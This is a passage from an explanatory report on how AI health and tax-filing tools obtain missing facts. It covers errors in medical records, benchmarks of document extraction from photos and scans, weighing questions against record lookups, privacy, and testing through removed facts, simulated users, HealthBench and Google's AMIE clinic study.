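Sayres and colleagues then tried an automatic correction, in which a second program rewrote any answer the rater flagged and the rater scored it again. Timing errors in answers based on the full notes fell from 162 to 4, and unsupported facts fell from 57 to 23. The same rater triggered the corrections and counted the remaining errors, so clinicians might still find mistakes that it missed.

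### Errors and gaps in the records themselves

A model that reads a record perfectly will still repeat the record's mistakes. Bell and colleagues' survey and the six-clinic trial showed that mistakes are common in doctors' notes and medication lists. The model in Google's study did little to catch such problems. It accepted physically impossible changes in height and weight, and it sometimes missed contradictions between notes.

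Some entries are accurate but easy to misread. The summary for an 88-year-old woman listed a stroke among her past conditions, with "Mother" in brackets. A model that overlooks that word will treat her as someone who has had a stroke. Some answers in the study did attribute relatives' illnesses to patients.

Other entries are accurate only for a while. A 30-year-old woman in the study asked about a cholesterol level of 223, and her record showed that she was about six weeks pregnant. Her question didn't mention the pregnancy, which was decisive because pregnancy raises cholesterol and rules out some treatments. A year later, the entry would be wrong, and a tool that still relied on it would give her the wrong advice about many medicines, including ibuprofen.

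An empty entry is harder to interpret than a wrong one. The summary for a 26-year-old man listed vitamin D as his only medicine and gave no conditions. He may be healthy, or he may have seen doctors whose records the summary didn't cover. A pharmacy's record will usually omit the aspirin someone buys at a supermarket, and a connected app may not include records from the clinic that prescribed a blood thinner. A record that lists no blood thinner therefore doesn't establish that the person takes none. A language model may not account for this, since most of the models in Su and Cardie's trivia tests asked fewer questions when given retrieved text.

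The record may also belong to the wrong person. A father who asks a chatbot connected to his records whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain may be asking for his teenage son. Sayres and colleagues didn't test questions asked on behalf of someone else. A tool with record access needs to find out who the advice is for before it looks anything up.

### Checking a pre-filled tax return

Tax returns are often pre-filled. The tax authority or a software company enters figures that employers and banks have reported, and the taxpayer checks them. Taxpayers don't have to remember the figures, but the accuracy of the information then depends on whether they correct mistakes.

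The German survey described earlier gives reason to doubt that they will. Most households that heard a false statement about their unemployment benefit did not correct it. A wrong figure on a tax return is a similar statement, and it looks official.

Users also have a financial reason to leave some errors uncorrected. Suppose the waiter's employer has wrongly counted the $3,000 service charge as tips, so her pre-filled return shows $18,000 in tips instead of $15,000 and her deduction is $3,000 too large. She may not notice the mistake, because she thinks of the service charge as a tip, and if she does notice, correcting it will raise her tax. She has more reason to look for errors that make her tax too high. The errors left after a user's review may therefore not be random.

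To get the user to actually check a figure, a tool can ask about the part most likely to be wrong, for example, "Does the $18,000 include any charge that the restaurant added to the bill automatically?" Answering takes more effort than clicking "confirm", but the waiter knows what to look for.

Some facts shouldn't be pre-filled. The waiter and her husband choose whether to file jointly each time they prepare a return, so last year's choice doesn't settle this year's. If the tool copies the old answer into the new return, she may overlook a decision that could affect as much as her whole deduction.

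### How accurately models read documents

When a user uploads a document, errors can first arise when the tool reads it. *ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 14 systems could extract facts from 370 business documents, including tax forms, scans and handwritten pages. Each system received a document and a list of fields, and had to return each field's value or mark it as blank. The score, out of 100, combines the share of expected values that the system found with the share of its returned values that were correct. On a simple form, the score is close to the percentage of fields the system got right.

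| System | Up to 10 pages | More than 50 pages | Scanned pages | Handwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus | 96.6 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 95.7 | 78.9 | 93.4 | 93.6 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 90.1 | 88.1 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87.9 | 27.9 | 71.1 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 77.4 | 35.8 | 67.4 | 67.7 |

The researchers work for the company that sells LlamaExtract, the product in the top row. Some systems also rejected the forms with the most fields, so low scores may partly reflect refusals rather than misreadings. The best scores still leave errors that matter. On a form with 40 fields, 94% accuracy means two or three wrong values.

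The models in the last two rows read the document in a single pass, which is closest to what happens when someone attaches a document to an ordinary chat. When they made errors on long documents, they usually left out entries rather than misreading them. A user who uploads a year of bank transactions might therefore get advice based on only the first few months, with nothing in the reply to show that the rest was left out.

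On crowded forms, the typical mistake was to invent a value for a blank field. This is dangerous during intake because it hides the need for a follow-up question. A blank next to "other income" or "current medicines" may mean "none" or "not filled in", and the tool should ask which.

AI models read documents less accurately from photos than from clean copies. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) tested 58 models on 1,475 generated pages, including invoices, medical records and contracts. Each page had a clean version and a "real" version, which was either a phone photo of a printout or screen, or a screenshot compressed by social media. The combined score for text, formulas and tables was an average of 11.61 points out of 100 lower on the real versions. Claude Opus 5 fell from 82.99 to 75.27, Gemini 3.6 Flash from 79.97 to 75.73, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 74.15 to 61.59. These scores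 measure how closely a model reproduced the whole page, including its layout, so a score of 75 doesn't mean that a quarter of the values were wrong.

The individual errors are easier to interpret. One model changed a shipping total from $426,370 to $420,370. Another dropped the total from a table of charges in a medical bill. Gemini 3.1 Pro misread a growth rate of 11% as 112% on a page with uneven lighting, although it read the figure correctly in the clean and photographed versions. A model reading a photo of a creased menu left out the word "Hazelnut", which would matter to someone checking for an allergy.

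Software can repair some photos before the model reads them. In *DocPTBench* (2025), photographing English documents raised the error score of Dolphin, a specialist reading model, from 20.5 to 57.5. Digitally flattening the pages lowered it to 27.3. Asking the user for a sharper, flatter photo may be simpler.

### From a misread unit to wrong advice

*MedRepBench* (2025) examined how models read laboratory reports from images and found that they repeatedly misread values and units in small print, mixed up rows or columns in complicated tables, and missed the marks that flag abnormal results. The models tested are now old, but newer ones may still have trouble with small print.

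Suppose a tired user photographs a blood test that shows a vitamin D level of 30 nmol/L, next to a normal range of 50 to 125. Vitamin D is also commonly measured in ng/mL, and 1 ng/mL equals 2.5 nmol/L. The model reads the 30 correctly but records the unit as ng/mL.

The recorded level is now equivalent to 75 nmol/L, which is comfortably normal, although the true result is low. The tool tells the user that vitamin D is not the problem, advises against a supplement and starts asking about sleep and stress. Every later question and answer would be reasonable if the unit were correct.

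Most of the checks described in the previous section would miss this unit error. A range limit would accept the result, because 30 is plausible in either unit. If the tool asks "Your vitamin D is 30, is that right?", the user will look at the page and say yes, so the question has to include the unit to be useful.

The best protection is that documents often give the same information twice. The report prints the normal range next to the result, and 30 is below the lower limit of 50 in any unit, so a program can compare the two numbers and detect that the model has called a low result normal. A similar check would have caught the error in the shipping total, because the document also gave the amount in words, which the model had copied correctly. This kind of check fails if the model also misreads the second version or does not read it.

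Showing the user where each value came from would also help, but models are poor at this. In tests by Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, the best system scored 84.9 out of 100 for giving a correct value and the right page, but only 46.4 when it also had to give the right place on the page. The general-purpose models and coding agents didn't report a location unless someone added that feature.

### When to ask, look up or do both

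Where a fact comes from largely determines how a tool should learn it.

| Kind of fact | What the tool should do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user knows it, or it concerns the present or the user's plans | Ask | Numbness, how the pain began, whether to file jointly |
| An institution produced it, and people remember it badly | Look it up, then show it with its date and unit | A test result, the tips an employer reported |
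| A mistake could do serious harm, and either source could miss it | Do both, and compare | Blood thinners, allergies, pregnancy |

Danger signs belong in the first row even when a full record is available, because no hospital's database will have a record of numbness that began this morning. OpenAI also notes that newly connected records can take several minutes to arrive.

A tool can miss fewer people by both asking users and checking their records. In the ibuprofen example, asking about blood thinners had no value if 20% of the people who took one said no. Suppose the record also misses 10% of the people who take one, because their prescriptions came from clinics outside the network. If the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, a tool that uses both sources will miss only 2% of people on blood thinners.

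| What the tool relies on | People on blood thinners it misses | Value of the information |
|---|---|---|
| The user's answer | 20% | 0 |
| The record | 10% | 1.5 |
| Both, with a yes from either counting as a yes | 2% | 3.2 |

The question is useless by itself, but it adds more than 1.6 points once the tool has the record, well above the 0.5-point penalty for asking it. Old entries reduce the gain slightly. If 5% of the people who don't take a blood thinner still have one on their record from years ago, they will get paracetamol instead of ibuprofen, which lowers the average by about 0.2. The tool can recover most of that loss by asking, "Your record lists warfarin, last prescribed in 2024. Do you still take it?"

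Checking a user's answers against pharmacy records helps only if the two contain different errors. Both omit the morning aspirin, because the user doesn't count it as a medicine and the pharmacy never recorded it. In that case, a better question ("including anything from a supermarket?") would help more than a second source.

If the tool shows the record first and asks the user to confirm it, many users will just agree, so their answer adds little. For the few facts where an error could cause serious harm, it makes sense for the tool to ask first, then check the record and raise any difference with the user. For routine facts, showing the record first is quicker and usually good enough. If the user's answer still differs from the record, the tool should treat the fact as unknown.

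### What users give up in privacy

A connected record can reveal years of diagnoses, including ones the user would never have mentioned to a chatbot, while a question about blood thinners reveals one fact. In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA binds hospitals and insurers but doesn't cover consumer health apps, as Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) points out. Microsoft also says HIPAA doesn't apply to most products of this kind. Users therefore depend heavily on each company's own policies, which Dale told Benton very few people read.

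OpenAI and Microsoft handle connected health records differently. OpenAI says it doesn't use the records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target advertising. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission each time it wants to use the records, but a user who picks "always allow" won't be asked again. If the user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but anything that has already appeared in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Microsoft says Copilot Health reads connected records without storing them, but it keeps health conversations, which can include details from those records, for 18 months unless the user deletes them sooner.

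Users may have to provide more personal data to connect their records to an AI tool. Google's Fitbit coach, for example, requires an ID and a selfie to link medical records, according to Neowin's *Google wants your entire medical history for its new Fitbit AI coach*.

A tool can reduce these drawbacks by fetching less. To answer the ibuprofen question, a chatbot needs a list of medicines and a few conditions, and HealthEx's separate commands would let it request just those. The clinicians in Google's study found answers based on a 269-word summary about as helpful as answers based on the full notes, so reading everything by default exposes far more of the record without an obvious benefit. If the summary lacks something the user asks about, such as a mammogram, the tool can request that one result.

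Uploading a document may reveal more than people realise. A photo of a lab report usually includes the patient's name, date of birth and other results unrelated to the question. Someone who wants a single result explained can instead type the value, unit and normal range, which reveals less and avoids the risk of the model misreading small print.

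## Testing the intake before and after release

A designer who has decided what a tool should ask, check and look up still has to find out whether it does so. It makes sense to test in five stages, starting with the cheapest and safest:

1. Remove a decisive fact from complete cases and see whether the tool asks for it.
2. Plant false facts and see whether the tool notices them.
3. Have simulated users hold whole conversations with the tool.
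4. Recruit real users, with professionals watching.
5. Release the tool and keep monitoring it.

### Removing facts and planting false ones

The first stage needs each case in two versions, one complete and one with the fact missing. A tool that asks the same question in both versions is not asking because the fact is missing.

The missing fact must be one that would change the advice, so that an answer without a question is clearly premature. Steenhuis and Harvey removed only such facts in their test of FETCH. Yang and Wu instead revealed fixed shares of the evidence in each case. With a quarter of the evidence, Qwen asked a question in 80% of cases. Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases both with three-quarters of the evidence and with all of it. Gemini may have diagnosed too early, or the last quarter of the evidence may not have mattered.

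In the second stage, some false facts should contradict something else in the case, such as a user who takes "no medicines" but later mentions a morning aspirin. Others should be implausible numbers. A few should be plausible and consistent, to show how much harm undetected errors do. The cases should also include true statements that sound odd, to test whether the tool challenges users too much. Where advice depends on an attitude, the designer can run the same case with two answers from the same person, as Bakshi and colleagues did.

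### Six measures and two invented tools

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and none of them mentions medicines or numbness. Of these, 100 take a blood thinner, 20 others have numbness and need to go to hospital, and the remaining 880 can safely take ibuprofen. They could use either of two tools: Quick, which usually answers at once, or Careful, which usually asks about medicines and numbness first. Everyone who gets advice follows it.

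| Measure | Formula | Quick | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive facts obtained | decisive facts learned ÷ decisive facts missing at the start | 32.5% | 90% |
| Needless questions | questions that could not change the advice ÷ all questions | 10% | 33% |
| Premature wrong answers | wrong advice given with a decisive fact unknown ÷ conversations that began with one missing | 7.5% | 0.5% |
| Referral rate | referrals ÷ all conversations | 1% | 6.8% |
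| Abandonment | users who left before getting advice ÷ all users who started | 1% | 7.7% |
| Correct final decisions | users who made the right decision ÷ all users who started | 91.5% | 87.8% |

Quick leads to more correct decisions because most people can take ibuprofen, so a developer who looked only at the last row would release it. But Quick fails 85 users, and 75 of them take a drug that could harm them or delay a trip to hospital. Careful fails 122, of whom 77 leave early, 40 go to a pharmacist or doctor they didn't need, and 5 get dangerous advice.

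The ranking also depends on which users are counted. Among users who stayed to the end, Careful would score 95.1% and Quick 92.4%, which reverses the order. That would overstate Careful's performance, because it excludes the users who quit partway, and seven of those who quit Careful take a blood thinner or need a hospital.

Premature wrong answers need their own row because an overall error rate can hide them. Yang and Wu similarly count wrong diagnoses made on incomplete evidence. When Qwen could also ask or refer, its wrong diagnoses fell by two overall but rose from 23 to 28 in the 150 states with incomplete evidence, though the change is small enough to be due to chance.

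The first measure gives partial credit, whereas Huang and colleagues' sufficiency measure requires enough facts to settle the answer. The second requires a judgement about each question, because a conversation's length is a poor guide to its usefulness. *PCP-Bot* (Ananda Rao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used simulated cases to test a voice chatbot that interviews patients before a doctor's appointment. When the patient's side of the conversation was longer, clinicians tended to rate the result as less relevant (a correlation of −0.39).

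### How HealthBench scores a question

Developers can also use HealthBench, a public benchmark that OpenAI introduced. It contains 5,000 health conversations that end with a message from the user, and the model being tested writes the next reply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, with a median of 11 per conversation, and another language model checks each reply against them.

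One of the seven themes is context-seeking. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe it as testing whether the model detects that important details are missing and asks for them. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the calculation:

score = points for all the criteria the reply meets ÷ total positive points available

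The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Hypothetical criteria for the sore back might give 10 points for asking about other medicines, 8 for asking about numbness and 7 for suggesting paracetamol in the meantime, and deduct 10 for recommending ibuprofen outright. A reply that asks both questions and suggests paracetamol scores 25/25. One that asks only about medicines and recommends ibuprofen before the user answers scores (10 − 10)/25, or zero. Criteria can also discourage needless questions. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a reply about a tuberculosis patient whose oxygen is falling earns points for not seeking unnecessary context.

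No one appears to have published context-seeking scores for the leading models of late 2026. The nearest figures come from related tests:

| System | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DR. INFO | 1,000 hard conversations, all criteria | 68% |
| DR. INFO | The same, criteria on context only | 62% |
| GPT-5 | 1,000 hard conversations, all criteria | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | The same | 42% |
| Google's AI Overviews | 495 context-seeking questions, criteria on accuracy and completeness only | 35.2% |

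Ravichandran and colleagues work for the company that makes DR. INFO. Their context criteria also cover things like adapting to the user's country. The last row comes from *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which examined the summaries at the top of Google's search results. The summaries scored 62.0% on questions about emergencies, much higher than on questions that lacked context. But the study left out the criteria for asking for more information, so it measured how well the summaries answered incomplete questions, not whether they identified the gaps.

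HealthBench grades only a single reply, so a good question earns points even if the user would ignore it, as most users did in one of Google's Wayfinding studies. The score also can't show whether the tool would have used the user's answer, asked a sensible second question or stopped asking at the right time. A reply with five good questions might score well and still make the user give up. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that a variant called HealthBench Professional adjusts scores for reply length, which may discourage padding but doesn't measure how often users give up.

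### What simulated users get wrong

Simulated users can supply the missing turns cheaply, but they make intake look easier than it is. In the Oxford study, simulated users chose the right level of care more often than real people did.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups used the same AI agent for 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. The simulated users were too cooperative and too alike. They gave complete information at the start and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they changed their approach without objecting, while people pushed back. The agent succeeded more often with simulated users than with people.

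The best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100 for overall resemblance to real users, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulated users also rated the agent too generously, with GPT-5.1 overrating how human it seemed by 55% of the rating scale. The people in this study were playing customers from written instructions, so users with real problems may differ even more from simulated ones.

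*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on similar shopping tasks. Simulated users overestimated the AI agent's performance on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on hard ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A developer therefore can't correct simulated results by subtracting a fixed amount, and the error may be largest for users the tool already serves badly.

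### Attempts at more lifelike users

Researchers have tried to make simulated users less helpful. Mansouri and colleagues built patients with communication barriers, and a system called PatientSim varies its patients' personality, language skill, memory and confusion. *When Should a Virtual Patient Ask?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated patient that asks its own questions. Eight language-model agents track factors such as how worried the patient is, what they feel they need to know and whether they trust the nurse, then decide whether the patient should speak up. Forty nursing students each talked to one of these patients, and nursing experts rated the patients' behaviour highly.

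A simulated patient who interrupts with "is it serious?" would usefully test whether an interviewer returns to its unanswered question. But Cai and colleagues designed their simulated patient for training nurses, and high ratings for plausible behaviour don't show that a tool would fail with it at the same points as with real patients.

Zhou and colleagues tested four simulators trained specifically to imitate people. All four scored lower (46.9 to 67.2) than an ordinary Qwen model of similar size (69.5).

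Giving the simulator a profile of the user seems more promising. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that simulators with profiles ranked AI assistants much as people did in mathematics tutoring and document writing. That supports using them to compare two versions of a tool, at least in those two fields, but it doesn't support trusting the abandonment rates they produce.

A developer can check a simulator against a small set of real conversations. Zhou and colleagues compare the two on each behaviour with this formula:

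similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller value) ÷ (the sum of both values)

If real users mention two relevant facts in their first message and simulated users mention five, the similarity is 100 × 4/7, or about 57. The developer could then set the simulator to reveal fewer facts at first and measure again.

### Google's AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of an AI interviewing real patients. The study tested Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. *The Lancet* has since published it (Schaekermann, 2026, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*).

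Patients typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. It kept a running summary, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of missing information, and used these to choose its questions. Before giving its assessment, it summarised the information it had gathered and invited corrections. It then presented possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

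A physician watched every chat on a shared screen and had to stop it if there was a risk of harm to anyone, serious distress, potential for clinical harm, or a request from the patient to end it. Of 114 patients who started, 100 finished and 98 went on to see a doctor. Twelve of the 14 who didn't finish were lost to technical problems or departures from the study's procedure. The other two chats turned out to be about pregnancy or mental health, which the study excluded. The clinic's records gave a different reason for both visits, so these topics emerged only during the chat.

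No physician stopped a chat, but Brodeur and colleagues report three remarks by supervisors. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one explained when to seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. The first two concerned danger signs, which a tool working alone would have to cover itself. The earlier figure of up to six remarks comes from Live Well News' summary of the published version.

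The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 55 of 98 cases (56%), among the first three in 73 (75%) and among the first seven in 88 (90%). Three doctors determined the final diagnosis from patients' records eight weeks later, without seeing AMIE's list. But the patients' own doctors had received that list, and no test confirmed the diagnosis in 52 cases, so the list may have influenced some of the diagnoses the researchers used to score it. Accuracy was also high in the 46 cases with a confirming test.

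Physicians who reviewed the transcripts of AMIE's consultations rated the medical history as inadequate in two cases, the family history in four and the medication history in one. They could spot questions that AMIE hadn't asked, but they couldn't tell when a patient had left out a fact.

AMIE's internal estimates of its confidence rose as each conversation went on, whether or not its list was right, and they did not predict its accuracy. This finding, from conversations with real patients, is evidence against using a confidence threshold to end an interview.

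The study had no comparison group of patients, but it compared AMIE's work with the doctors'. Reviewers who didn't know the source found AMIE's diagnoses and plans about as good as the doctors', though less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors could examine the patient and read both the medical record and AMIE's transcript, so they had information that AMIE didn't.

Clinic staff had also screened out emergencies, and nobody in the study needed emergency care, so AMIE's response to a real emergency remains untested. Participants needed a computer, received $25 (later $50) and knew that a physician was watching. They rated AMIE less favourably than actors playing patients had in earlier studies, which suggests that human stand-ins, too, can make a tool look better than it is. Google's parent company funded the research.

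Zero stops in 100 chats offers only limited reassurance. Even if 3% of chats required a stop, about one in twenty samples of 100 chats would include none that did.

### Other field studies

Breda and colleagues' study of Fitbit users is far larger and does have a comparison group. Brodeur and colleagues review several more studies. In one, patients talked to a language model before seeing a specialist, which made consultations more efficient and made patients feel that their care was better coordinated. Another looked back at an AI intake system for online urgent care and found that its diagnoses and plans could be useful. A third found that a chatbot on a health advice line was feasible and generally safe. None of these findings includes the share of decisive facts that the tools obtained or the share of users' final decisions that were correct.

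### Monitoring after release

Some services have people check every response. Brodeur and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from Alan Health, for which a physician must rate every reply within 15 minutes. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate.

The developer of a tool with millions of users can't read every conversation, so it has to choose which ones to review. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how often each fault occurs. A second sample should cover conversations more likely to contain serious failures, such as those that mention a danger sign, end in a referral or break off just after a sensitive question. The random sample has to be large to rule out rare faults. To be reasonably sure that a fault affects fewer than one conversation in 1,000, reviewers have to read about 3,000 without finding it.

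The developer should also repeat the first two stages whenever the model changes. Halfway through the Boston study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were slow. They expected minimal loss in performance, and could have tested that within hours using cases with missing facts.

The developer can get abandonment and referral rates from logs, but not the user's final decision. To learn that, the developer has to contact a sample of users, including those who left early, some days later and ask what they did. The log would look the same whether someone who closed the chat after a question about numbness went to hospital or took the ibuprofen.
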